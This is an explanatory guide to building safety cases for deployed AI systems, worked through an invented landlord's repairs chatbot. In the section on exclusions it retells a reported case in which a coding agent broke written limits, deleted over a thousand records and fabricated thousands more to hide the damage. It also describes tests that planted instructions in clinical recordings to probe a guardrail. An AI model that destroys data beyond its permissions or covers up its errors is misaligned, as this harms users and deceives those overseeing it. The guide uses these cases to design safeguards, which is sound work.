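# Writing a short safety case for a deployed AI system: what each part must establish

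## What a safety case is and what a short one contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft, and whoever decides whether such a system may go into service reads the case first. A full case can be very long because it covers the whole system and then its components. A short case presents the whole argument in a few pages and cites the evidence instead of reproducing it.

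Safety cases originated in Britain. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site, after which the nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. Other industries followed, mostly after their own disasters. Offshore oil adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Before safety cases, regulators mostly wrote design rules and companies followed them. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), critics objected that this approach gave developers little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole.

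AI companies and researchers have taken up safety cases in the last few years, mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. For these models, the main question is whether the model has dangerous abilities at all, whoever uses it. Habli and colleagues distinguish these cases from the older kind, which concerns an AI system with a defined job in a known place.

The following example of the older kind is invented, including its figures. A housing association (a non-profit landlord) wants to offer its tenants a "repairs assistant", a chat system that answers their questions and books repair visits. It runs on a language model from an outside supplier. At full use it would handle 40,000 conversations a year, and in about 200 of them a tenant would report an emergency such as a gas leak.

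### The definition and the burden of proof

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) gives a much-cited definition of a safety case. It requires a contractor to produce "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument and evidence must together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

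Roughly, a case is comprehensible if the person who has to decide can follow it, valid if the conclusion follows from the support, and compelling if it would persuade a sceptic. The last phrase of the definition limits all the rest, so a case for tenants who ask about a dripping tap does not carry over to care-home residents who ask about their medication, even if the software is the same. A system can be safe and still carry some risk. An earlier wording of the standard, which Habli and colleagues quote, had "acceptably safe", and the 2023 text still leaves it to an accountable person to judge whether the risk is tolerable.

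Along with the definition, Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe enough. Software is often released under the opposite assumption, that a product can ship unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. If the association has no evidence about how the assistant answers tenants who write in Polish, for example, that gap counts against release in a safety case, even though nobody has found a fault.

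The author of the case carries this burden. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes a change in European regulation that "shifted" responsibility "back onto the developers and operators", who now had to present the argument themselves. For British military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* puts the burden on the operator, as the party that understands the system. In the repairs example, the operator is the association (the deployer), not the company that trained the language model (the developer). The association can use the supplier's assurances as evidence, but it cannot hand over the burden to the supplier. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for its project teams, similarly rules out passing a project's safety responsibilities to an adviser or regulator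 whose advice the project has followed.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the people who must prove the system safe are usually the people who want to release it, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (Military Aviation Authority, 2019) describes one common result, the "apologetic" safety case, in which the design is already final and its writers build the best argument they can from whatever evidence exists. At worst they produce what *Zen and safety cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls "paper safety", a phrase from Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft.

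As part of its remedy, the Ministry of Defence says its teams should keep trying to refute their own safety case for as long as the system is in use, and it accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion. Safety cases have a long history, but Habli and colleagues report that industries have adopted them because the approach looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it makes systems safer.

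### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that someone could dispute. Evidence is recorded material such as test results, incident logs and suppliers' documents. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the same three components in its guidance on AI. A safety case is one kind of assurance case. Assurance cases make this kind of argument about any property, such as fairness or security, and the ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases* covers them in general.

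For the repairs assistant, one small piece of the case might look like this:

- Claim: a tenant who reports a smell of gas gets the gas emergency number in the assistant's first reply.
- Evidence: in the pre-release test, the first reply to every message about gas contained the number.
- Argument: the test messages came from the association's own call records, so they resemble what tenants will write, and the version in the test is the version that goes into service.

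The third line is needed, even though the first two look sufficient, because it is the one a reader can argue with. Someone who has worked on the repairs desk might object that call records are notes written by staff in tidy English, whereas a frightened tenant types "smells funny in kitchn". If that objection is right, the test result is still true, but the claim no longer follows from it. The Military Aviation Authority calls evidence without argument "meaningless", however good or plentiful it is.

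Specialists, too, can leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to add to the risk of cyberattacks. Its researchers wanted to make explicit an argument that evaluators already make implicitly whenever they cite capability tests as proof of safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found that the template attached evidence directly to one claim, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. This is a fair criticism of a detail, but it hardly undermines the template's purpose, since the paper could identify the missing step only because the template wrote out the argument's structure.

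### Documents that resemble a safety case

An organisation about to release an AI system often already has many safety documents. Most of them can serve as evidence, but they usually don't include an argument that the evidence is sufficient for the decision at hand.

The document most similar to a safety case is the risk assessment, in which people list what could go wrong and score each item for likelihood and severity. A safety case needs that list, and Feakins and colleagues say that risk management informs and underpins the case. But separate scores don't show how risks are connected. Suppose the association's assessment has twelve hazards, all scored "low", and eight of those scores depend on a human answering the emergency telephone line at night. If nobody staffs the line one weekend, those eight risks rise together, which a reader could not have foreseen from the twelve separate rows.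 Under British defence policy, a simple risk assessment is not enough for a complex system, because the people responsible have to understand cumulative and interrelated risks. The Military Aviation Authority gives this as the reason for requiring a safety case.

A test report records what happened when somebody tried the system. *Safety cases explained*, an introduction on the web forum LessWrong, says that testers ask whether they found problems, while people writing a safety case ask whether they can prove that the system is safe. The distinction matters most when the tests go well. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aerospace, where systems are safe to deploy because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and a bird-strike test is one step among many. The association sees almost none of the decisions behind the language model it buys. Its safety case will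 therefore have to rely on tests more than an aircraft engineer would be comfortable with, which is a reason to spell out what those tests can support.

Whoever writes a checklist chooses its items in advance, usually without the particular system in mind, so the association could tick every box and still miss a hazard the writer never thought of. The ICO associates box-ticking with one-size-fits-all standards and retrospective governance, and recommends starting an assurance case from the risks of the specific application.

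Model cards and system cards are documents in which AI developers describe a model or product, typically with its tests and known limits. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, points out that such documents do not verify safety by themselves. They are useful because they let outsiders inspect the developer's claims. The association has a further difficulty because the supplier's card is about the language model. The repairs assistant consists of that model, the association's instructions to it, a booking system and the staff who act on the bookings, and a fault in any of these could harm a tenant.

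A safety framework is a developer's policy for managing risk across all its frontier systems. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case could draw on such a framework. Whoever writes the case would then have to show that the system complies with the framework, and justify the framework by explaining why a system that meets it poses no unacceptable risk.

### Two published outlines

Two public bodies have published outlines of what goes into a safety case report. They use that term for the summary that decision-makers read, and "safety case" for the whole body of argument and evidence behind it. A short safety case is close to such a report.

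NHS Scotland's *Clinical Safety Case Report* is a template for digital health products, with fourteen numbered sections and six appendices. The people filling it in also note which standards their process is based on. An annex to the UK Ministry of Defence procedure lists typical contents under ten headings plus appendices, and project teams adapt the list to their own equipment.

Both begin with an executive summary, then describe the system, its scope and the assumptions behind the work. Both also set limits on use. NHS Scotland has a section for intended use, and the Ministry has one for operators that gives the conditions the system may operate in and any restrictions. Each includes a hazard log (the table that records each hazard with its causes, safeguards, risk and owner) and an account of residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Each has a conclusion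 and recommendations near the end. Both also cover what happens after release, which NHS Scotland calls post-market surveillance and the Ministry addresses through arrangements for feedback, reporting and audit.

Each outline includes things the other lacks. NHS Scotland's has a section for reasonably foreseeable misuse, an appendix for the risk scoring matrix and acceptance criteria, and a formal statement of acceptance of risk, which records whether deployment can go ahead. But none of its fourteen sections is for the argument. An author could complete them all without explaining why the safeguards are enough; the closest part is an appendix on what counts as evidence that a safeguard exists. The Ministry's outline has places for a summary of the argument and evidence, and for counter-evidence, meaning findings that might invalidate the case, along with what the project did about them.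 It has no heading for misuse, and the rules on who signs and which changes require a revision are elsewhere in the Ministry's procedure.

### The seven parts

Merging the two outlines gives seven parts, though some of the grouping is a matter of judgement. Hazards and the acceptance criterion (the rule, fixed in advance, for how much residual risk is tolerable) go together because a risk score is hard to use without a limit to compare it with. Doubts go next to the signature because whoever signs the case also accepts its doubts. Neither outline has a separate heading for the top claim, the single sentence that the rest of the case is meant to justify. In a document of a few pages, it makes sense to put that claim first so that readers know what the rest has to support.

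| Part | Question to answer | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Top claim and the decision it serves | What does the reader have to accept, and what decision depends on it? | The sentence would fit a competitor's product equally well, or nobody can name the decision. |
| 2. System description | What does the case answer for, and what does it treat as surroundings? | The supplier could replace the language model and every line of the description would still be true. |
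| 3. Intended use | Who may use the system, for what, where and under what conditions, and what misuse can one expect? | The description fits only users who behave as the designers hoped. |
| 4. Hazards and acceptance criterion | Who could come to harm and how, and how much risk is tolerable? | The log lists software faults without the harm to people, or the authors chose the limit after seeing the results. |
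| 5. Argument and evidence | Why is this evidence enough for this claim? | Links to reports stand where the reasons should be. |
| 6. Doubts, residual risk and sign-off | What could make the claim false, what risk remains, and who accepts it? | The authors list no doubts, or a department signs instead of a named person. |
| 7. Monitoring and update triggers | Which events or measurements oblige the owner to review the case or suspend the system? | The only trigger is a date in the calendar, or nobody receives the measurements. |

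The parts are ordered by how they depend on one another. The Military Aviation Authority wants the operating context settled before work starts on an explicit argument, because the hazards depend on that context. If the association later opens the assistant to its contractors as well as its tenants, part 3 changes, part 4 probably gains some hazards, and the evidence in part 5 may no longer apply.

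Much of what the seven parts omit is record-keeping, such as workshop dates, version histories and progress against the project plan, which can stay in linked files. For the links, the Ministry of Defence's 2023 standard has a sensible rule that a reader starting from the report should in principle be able to reach the complete case, or any counter-evidence.

AI safety cases have no single standard template, and these seven parts are a synthesis that other authors might divide differently. Buhl and colleagues use four components (scope, objectives, arguments and evidence) and include the conditions for a new case among the assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims into three types and arguments into at least five. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover doubts that anyone could easily write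 an industry standard for frontier models, because the cases will be complicated and judgements about them will be unprincipled. British law does not settle the matter either. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the absence of safety evidence before release among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

Feakins and colleagues object to proposals for turning safety case arguments into rigid standards, because the method depends on fitting the argument to the context. They would be wary of a fixed outline for the same reason. A seven-part table carries this risk too, since people can fill in the headings without fitting the argument to their system. The risk is smaller if the headings set only the questions and the writers still have to work out the answers for their own system.

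### Wording the top claim

Buhl and colleagues give the most useful rule for the top claim, which is that it has to be about an outcome. Claims about the product, such as that the design follows a standard, and claims about the process, such as that the team used the best available tests, may be true even if the system hurts people.

A bad top claim for the repairs assistant would be:

> The repairs assistant uses a leading language model, has passed all its tests and is safe.

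The first part is about the product and the second about the process. The third does concern an outcome, but it has no limits. It covers every user, every purpose and every future version, and no amount of evidence could support that. A better attempt:

> Version 1 of the repairs assistant is acceptably safe for the association's tenants to use on its website to ask about repairs and book visits, while staff are answering the emergency telephone line.

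It informs the decision on whether to open the assistant to all tenants. A critic can check each phrase. "Version 1" ties the claim to a particular piece of software, so changing the model reopens the question. "Acceptably safe" refers to the acceptance criterion in part 4, which the association has to set before it sees the results. In their sketch of a safety case for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues include the limit in the safety objective: risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. A landlord needs a very different limit, but still has to state one. The tenants, the website and the two tasks summarise the intended use. A manager can verify the condition about the telephone line on any given night, and if it isn't met, the claim no longer holds.

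An average over all conversations is a poor top claim when nearly all the serious harm could come from one in 200 of them, even though a percentage can look more rigorous than either version. Suppose the association claimed that the assistant handles 99 per cent of conversations correctly. That would allow 400 errors in 40,000 conversations a year, but users report an emergency in only about 200 conversations a year. The assistant could get every emergency wrong and still meet the target. Accuracy figures may well belong in part 5, as evidence for particular claims.

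It also helps to write the sentence before the results are in. Anyone who starts from the results can always find a sentence that fits them, which produces an apologetic safety case. Narrowing the claim later is legitimate if the use narrows too. If the tests go badly for tenants who write in languages other than English, the association can restrict the claim to English, as long as it also directs those tenants to the telephone. If it changes only the sentence, those tenants will keep using the system without a safety case that covers them.

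## Describing the system and stating its intended use

The top claim for the repairs assistant concerns "Version 1" and limits its use to tenants, a website and two tasks. Parts 2 and 3 of the case, the system description and the intended use, explain what those words mean. Neither part argues that anything is safe, but if the writer rushes them or copies them from the supplier's brochure, someone who later has a test result may not be able to tell whether it applies to the system that tenants are using.

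### What the description has to fix

The model is only one of the things that determine what an AI product does, though people usually identify the product by its model. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* makes this point about AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions on their own. An agent consists of a model and its objective, prompts, memory, data, tools and credentials, and changing any of these can change the risk even if the model stays the same. A company can therefore keep an accurate list of its models and still overlook the agents that use them.

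A description that gives only the model's name does not distinguish a product with safeguards from the same product without them, and the two can have different error rates. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) contains an example. It comes from a programme in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with companies whose products fit awkwardly into its rules, and it collects the companies' own accounts, which are not MHRA policy. One company, TORTUS AI, makes a "scribe" that transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. The company measured how often a note contained invented material that could affect a clinical decision, such as a diagnosis or prescription. Software divided each note into short pieces and compared them with the transcript, and a second language model judged whether the unsupported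 pieces could affect a decision. Across 580 real consultations, 39 per cent of notes had at least one such piece with the product's two safeguards off, and 20 per cent with both on.

The entry for the model needs a name and a version. CHAI (2024), a draft documentation template from the American Coalition for Health AI, has fields for both, and for the name and contact details of every third party whose product is part of the system. It has no field for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model before each conversation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes prompts among the things that make an AI system's behaviour vary, so this is a serious gap for a chat system. Suppose a manager at the housing association adds "keep replies under 60 words" to the prompt because tenants read the replies on their phones. The model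 might then leave out the gas emergency number, and a record of only models and suppliers would not show that the prompt had changed.

Retrieved data means the documents and records that the system looks up while writing an answer. The description should identify the collection and name the people who can edit it, since the system will pass on any error in the boiler guidance to tenants as advice.

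The description of a system's tools should list every operation the system's account can perform, even if the designers expect the model to use only some of them. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, observes that people authorise tasks, while agents work through operations such as running a command or changing a record. Each operation can look reasonable while the whole sequence does damage. For example, "books repair visits" describes a task, but the account used for it may also be able to move and cancel visits, including those of other tenants.

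An entry such as "staff review the output" is too vague to explain the human roles. A more precise description can use the four degrees of autonomy in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that writes common guidance. At the lowest degree, a person considers the output before deciding anything. Under supervision, the output takes effect without approval, but somebody is watching and can intervene. Under conditional autonomy, the software acts alone on some results and refers the rest to a person. Under full autonomy, it acts alone on all results.

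On this scale, the repairs assistant's bookings would count as supervised if staff check the diary every day. Its advice would count as non-autonomous because the tenant decides what to do with it, although a tenant who asks whether a boiler is safe to use can hardly judge the answer. A label is therefore not enough, and the description should also say who checks, what that person sees and what can still be changed by then. Even a well-described check may weaken with time. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that delegates discussing the scribe and a similar product expected that clinicians might stop checking notes as the system proved accurate.

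One way to catch omissions is to follow a single message from the tenant's keyboard to the end of its effects, as TORTUS AI does in its account of the path from audio recording to finished letter. For the repairs assistant, the resulting description might look like this, with all the details invented:

| Element | Entry for Version 1 |
|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's general-purpose language model, dated release of 3 March, with no further training by the association. It keeps no memory between conversations. |
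| System prompt | Prompt 14, two pages. Only the repairs manager can approve a change. |
| Retrieved data | 85 pages of repairs guidance, which two named officers can edit, plus the tenant's address and open repairs. No access to rent or health records. |
| Tools and permissions | Read the free visit slots; create a routine visit for the tenant who is logged in. |
| Safeguards | Three filters, all separate from the model. One looks for signs of an emergency in the tenant's message and puts the right telephone number at the top of the reply. One detects languages other than English. One blocks replies that contain instructions for work on gas or mains electricity. |
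| Human roles | A repairs officer checks new bookings on the next working day and can change them. Nobody reads the answers before tenants do. |
| Suppliers | The model company, the firm that hosts the chat page, and the maker of the booking system. |

The first row includes a date because it would become false if the supplier replaced the model. Part 7 covers how the association finds out about such a change. The prompt and the guidance pages can stay in linked files, as long as the links lead to the exact versions that the association tested.

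### Where the system ends

A list of components doesn't settle the scope of a safety case, so safety engineers draw a system boundary between what the case covers and what it treats as the surroundings. According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), the inside usually consists of the parts that the designer controls. If the boundary is too small, the argument omits some risks, and if it is too big, the people writing the case have to address risks they can do nothing about.

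Suppose the association defined the system as the chat window alone. A tenant reports water dripping through a light fitting, the assistant records this correctly, and the booking system puts the visit in the routine queue, ten days away. The chat worked as designed, but the safety case doesn't cover the delay. At the other extreme, the association might include the national gas emergency service, because tenants with a gas leak depend on it. The association would then have to argue that an engineer will arrive in time, which it can neither ensure nor test.

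For a bought-in model, though, responsibility is a better guide to the boundary than control. The association has no say in how the supplier trains the model, and *A Structured Approach* points out that suppliers may also update a model outside the system owner's control. A boundary based on control alone would therefore exclude the model, and the case would take for granted the component most likely to give a tenant bad advice. Long also refers to responsibility, describing a boundary as too small when it misses things the designer is responsible for. The association chose the model and puts its output in front of tenants, so the model belongs inside. The description can then record what the association can do about the model, such as choosing the release, requiring notice of changes in the contract, or switching the service off.

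It is harder to decide whether the emergency telephone line belongs inside the system boundary. The association runs the line, which is a reason to include it, but the line predates the assistant and also serves tenants who never open the chat. The top claim places the line in the system's surroundings and makes its staffing a condition, which is defensible only if somebody checks that condition. Anything left outside the boundary becomes an assumption in the case, and each assumption needs someone who would notice if it stopped being true. A simple mechanism could do most of the checking here by closing the chat and showing only emergency numbers on the page whenever nobody is logged in to the telephone line.

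Long doubts that this method carries over to highly capable AI systems. In Long's view, applying it to them raises the hard scientific problems studied in agent foundations (roughly, the theory of what an agent is and how it reasons). Drawing the boundary is the first step of the method, so trouble there would affect every later step. One topic in the field, embedded agency, concerns agents that are part of the environment they reason about. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* applies this topic to language models and is unconvinced that strong safety assurances are possible for a system whose designers did not plan for formal verification.

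It is especially hard to draw a boundary around an agent that can write programs, leave notes for its later self and start other agents. An hour after release, things the diagram showed outside the system may be doing part of its work. The problem is much smaller for an assistant with two booking operations and no memory, because its routes to the outside world fit in one row of a table. This is a good reason to give a system few permissions, and to distrust a two-page description of a system that has many.

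### The parts of an intended-use statement

IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. Its guidance includes a template statement for makers of medical software, and most of the template is useful outside medicine.

The sample first gives the name of the software, its medical purpose (such as diagnosis), the condition it addresses and the intended patients. It then gives the intended users and the environment in which they will use the software. A sentence then covers contraindications, which are circumstances in which nobody should use the product. The remaining sentences cover the inputs and outputs, how people should use the outputs, where the outputs fit into the clinical work and what they contribute to the final decision. IMDRF advises makers to be specific and avoid open-ended language, but it does not want them to treat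 its guidance as a checklist.

The sample lists patients and users separately because they are often different people. A radiologist uses the software, but the result affects the patient. Tenants use the repairs assistant, but a gas leak endangers everyone in the building, including neighbours who don't use the assistant. A contractor could also be hurt if the booking describes a live electrical fault as a broken lampshade. Who is affected can also determine whether an output counts as medical advice. Delegates at the MHRA workshop regarded a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day as ordinary lifestyle advice, but felt that it could be medical advice for patients on obesity medication.

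The role of the output is the easiest element to reduce to a phrase such as "provides information". IMDRF suggests asking whether the software adds to an existing process or replaces it, and whether it lets people do a task that used to require someone with more expertise. Before the repairs assistant was introduced, a trained call handler listened to the tenant, asked a follow-up question or two and decided how urgent the fault was. That decision now depends on how the tenant words a message and how the model interprets it. The association may have good reasons for the change, but a reader who sees only "answers questions about repairs" would not know it had happened.

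IMDRF's sample has no separate place for foreseeable misuse, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines both that and intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, the technical documentation and any promotional or sales material. A British landlord with only British tenants would normally fall outside the Act, but the reference to sales material is still worth borrowing. If the association puts up posters that invite tenants to "ask us anything, day or night", those posters are evidence of what it intends, whatever is written in part 3 of the safety case. Product names can also be evidence of intent, and the workshop delegates advised makers of non-clinical tools to avoid names like "Clinical Companion".

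The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It need not involve bad intent. According to Long, safety engineers usually concentrate on intended use and leave adversarial use aside. Much foreseeable misuse falls between the two. A tenant who smells gas and reports it in the chat, although the page tells her to telephone, is misusing the assistant in this sense but doing nothing wrong. Misuse through other AI systems is a newer possibility. For example, a tenant might tell his own AI agent to get the tap fixed as soon as possible, and the agent might book every free slot it finds.

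### Systems with no single use

One objection to stating an intended use is that a general-purpose model doesn't have a single one. The model behind the repairs assistant can also draft a will, debug a program or discuss a rash, so the association seems to be inventing an intended use, and it could never list every use it excludes.

As a description of the model, this is correct. But engineers have always written safety cases for a technology in a particular use, such as a nuclear power station, rather than for nuclear fission itself. The association's case covers its own deployment. CHAI also limits its template to an AI solution applied in context and excludes general foundation models. Its worked example is software that flags suspected bleeding in the brain on head scans of adults. The AI Act also ties responsibility to use. A company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system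 so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider.

A case can also cover a defined class of uses, but this requires more evidence. TORTUS AI's scribe is not tied to any disease, and clinicians use it in general practice, hospitals and emergency care. When the company tested it, the available simulated consultations were heavily weighted towards infections, while heart and circulatory conditions were the most common in real use. Users had also customised the note format, producing hundreds of templates, too many to test one by one. Anyone claiming that such a product is safe for "any consultation" would have to show that the evidence is spread across that class, or narrow the class until it is.

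Neither reply helps a developer who releases a model for anyone to use, because there is no single deployment to describe. This is partly why safety cases for frontier models concentrate on what the model can do. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must still publish a report that includes its intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use. The law does not say how specific the list must be, so a developer could probably comply with a very broad one. A deployer can still check its planned use against the published restrictions. If the supplier's terms rule out emergency services, for instance, the association should find out before it writes part 3 whether directing tenants to an emergency number is allowed.

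These replies do not fully answer the objection. Narrowing the purpose narrows the claim, but a tenant can still reach the model's other abilities by asking an ordinary question on the chat page.

### What the Airlock companies found about purpose

MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists the scope of intended purpose as one of three critical, unresolved areas. Two companies with language-model products worked on this area, and their accounts are the closest thing available to a test of whether a written purpose can keep such a product within its intended use.

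Numan, an online healthcare company, has a chat-based coach called Nu for people on its weight-loss programme. It presents Nu as a wellbeing product that does not diagnose or treat. Participants at a workshop considered four versions of Nu. The simplest gave general lifestyle tips, and later versions added sleep and diet data, then clinician-reviewed blood tests, and finally a memory of the user's history. Participants easily accepted the simplest version as non-medical, but began to have trouble when blood tests were added. Telling a user that her iron is low might be information, but saying "iron deficiency" or suggesting supplements comes much closer to diagnosis and treatment.

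The group did not find an exact threshold, but it broadly agreed that disclaimers would not settle the question if the product itself encouraged people to rely on it for health advice. Participants also considered examples of the product's outputs more useful than careful wording. Because Numan's exercise was a discussion of descriptions and hypothetical features, it is evidence of how informed people interpret a statement of purpose, but it provides little evidence of how users behave. Still, adding examples would take very little effort. The association could attach ten sample conversations to part 3, including some in which the assistant should decline to answer.

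TORTUS AI's statement of purpose rules out replacing a clinician's decisions about diagnosis, prescriptions, monitoring or treatment, and the company had evidence about how its system behaves. One of the system's two safeguards, the Context Guardrail, screens the free text that clinicians can add to a recording, and is meant to catch instructions such as "include the most likely diagnosis". When the company planted such instructions in simulated consultations, 56 per cent of notes contained inventions that could sway a clinician's decisions. The guardrail alone reduced that share to 42 per cent.

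In real consultations the share also fell, from 39 to 30 per cent, but the proportion of text affected hardly changed and the company found no significant effect. It attributes this to real users rarely giving such instructions. The other safeguard, which compares the draft with the transcript and removes or revises unsupported text, reduced the real-world share to 17 per cent by itself. In everyday use, the scribe seems to have gone outside its intended use mainly because the model made things up, without anyone misusing it.

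These percentages may overstate the danger, because the judging model counted any invented content that could plausibly affect a decision, including a standard line telling the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse. The comparison between the safeguards is more useful than the percentages themselves. If the association guarded only against tenants who try to trick the assistant, it could miss a more common failure, in which someone asks an honest question about a fuse that keeps tripping and the assistant confidently answers when it shouldn't.

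TORTUS AI concluded that classifying such products by intended purpose alone may not be enough. The MHRA has not adopted that view as policy, though its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) recommends updating the guidance on intended purpose to reflect AI.

### Exclusions and what enforces them

Excluding medical questions from the intended use does not by itself remove the need to test the system's answers to them. The top claim is about what happens to tenants, and an exclusion written in a document they will never read does not change that.

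Huang retells a case from *Fortune* in which an investor was building software with an AI coding agent from Replit. The investor had set limits and written the main ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and fabricated about 4,000 user records to cover the damage. The limits were only written instructions, and the agent still had the access it needed to break them. This is a single secondhand anecdote, but the explanation in Solicitors Journal applies generally: language models interpret instructions rather than execute them as fixed rules, so a ban in a prompt does not make the banned action technically impossible.

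Account permissions and external filters give more support. If the booking account has no permission to cancel visits, the assistant cannot cancel one, whatever happens in the conversation. A filter outside the model can fail, but the association can test it separately and knows when it has changed. A disclaimer on the page works only if the tenant reads and follows it. Delegates at the MHRA workshop thought disclaimers alone were not enough and wanted technical guardrails, such as restricting responses to predefined uses or disabling diagnostic outputs in tools that are not for clinical use.

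They also saw a risk that people who meet too many restrictions will turn to a general-purpose chatbot that has none. A tenant with no heating who gets a bare refusal from the assistant may do the same, so every refusal should come with a telephone number or some other way to get help.

Some uses are impossible to exclude. Some tenants would report emergencies in the chat even if the association wrote "not for emergencies" in the intended use and put a notice on the page. Excluding emergencies would therefore leave nearly all the serious risk out of the safety case. It makes more sense to include recognising a possible emergency and giving the right number in the intended use, and to exclude judging how dangerous the situation is or advising the tenant how to deal with it.

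### Part 3 for the repairs assistant

With that division in place, and the details again invented, the statement could read:

> The repairs assistant, Version 1, gives written answers to questions about repairs and books routine visits. Adult tenants of the association use it in English on the association's website, while staff are answering the emergency telephone line. It uses the tenant's message, address and open repairs. Staff do not check the answers before tenants act on them. Bookings take effect at once, and a repairs officer checks them on the next working day. If a message suggests an emergency, the assistant gives the right emergency number and no other advice. Its mistakes could harm tenants, other people in the building and visiting contractors.

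Writing the description out in full has exposed a weakness. A booking made on a Friday evening isn't checked until Monday, so if the assistant has mistaken an urgent fault for a routine one, nobody will notice all weekend. The association now has to decide whether to change the rota or accept the delay.

The exclusions follow, each with whatever enforces it:

| Excluded use | What enforces the exclusion | How it could still happen |
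|---|---|---|
| Cancelling or moving a visit | The booking account lacks the permission. | Somebody widens the permissions later. |
| Conversations in languages other than English | The language filter sends a fixed message with telephone numbers, translated where possible. | A very short or mixed message, such as "gaz w kuchni" (Polish for "gas in the kitchen"), gets past the filter. |
| Instructions for work on gas or mains electricity | The system prompt forbids them and the reply filter blocks them. | The model phrases the instructions in a way that the filter does not recognise. |
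| Judging how dangerous an emergency is | The system prompt forbids it, and the emergency filter adds the number. | The tenant uses none of the words on the filter's list, and the model offers reassurance. |
| Medical, legal and rent questions | The system prompt forbids answers. | The model answers anyway. |

The rows support claims of different strength. The association can claim that the assistant cannot cancel a visit, and a technician can confirm this by inspecting the account. It can claim only that the assistant usually declines medical questions, and it needs test results to say how often. The rest of the case should still account for medical conversations. If a tenant asks whether damp in the bedroom explains her baby's cough, the assistant's answer is part of what the system does.

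Part 3 ends with the misuse the association expects. Carers and relatives will write on tenants' behalf, sometimes from another address where they can't see the fault. Children will use a parent's login. Some tenants will ask how to restart a boiler that has cut out for the third time that day, and others will exaggerate a fault to get an earlier visit. A few will have their own AI agents make bookings for them. Repairs desk staff probably know most of this behaviour from telephone calls and can add to the list. The harm that each kind of misuse could cause belongs in the hazard log.

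## Listing hazards and setting the acceptable level of risk

Parts 2 and 3 describe the repairs assistant and the people who will use it, including the misuse the association expects. In part 4, the authors use a hazard log to list the ways someone could get hurt, and an acceptance criterion to state how much of that risk the association will tolerate.

### Hazard, hazardous event, harm and risk

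A hazard is a potential source of harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase. Somebody slipping on the water is a hazardous event, and a wrist broken in the fall is the harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

One hazard of the repairs assistant is that it can fail to recognise an emergency. The hazardous event is a particular occasion when it does so, such as the evening a tenant writes "funny smell by the cooker" and the assistant offers a visit next week without giving the gas emergency number. The harm is any injury that results if the gas ignites. Most such events will end without injury, because the leak is small or the tenant telephones anyway. One missed emergency a year is therefore a much smaller risk than one injury a year, and whoever keeps the log has to make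 clear which of the two they are counting.

Software rarely hurts anyone directly. IMDRF notes that its hazards mostly concern information that is wrong, unsuitable or late, and that the harm depends on how someone uses it. "The model makes things up" is therefore an incomplete hazard entry. The entry also has to describe how an invented answer could harm someone, such as a tenant who resets a faulty boiler because the assistant said it was safe.

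### Running a hazard workshop

One common way to find hazards is the structured what-if technique. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* describes it as combining checklists with "what if?" brainstorming by a team from several disciplines. The technique comes from the chemical industry, where engineers wanted something quicker than checking a plant item by item.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a two-hour session of this kind on a London service in which pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two facilitators led three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer through a diagram of the service's tasks. At each step, the facilitators asked what would happen if it went wrong, for example if nobody obtained the clinic's patient list.

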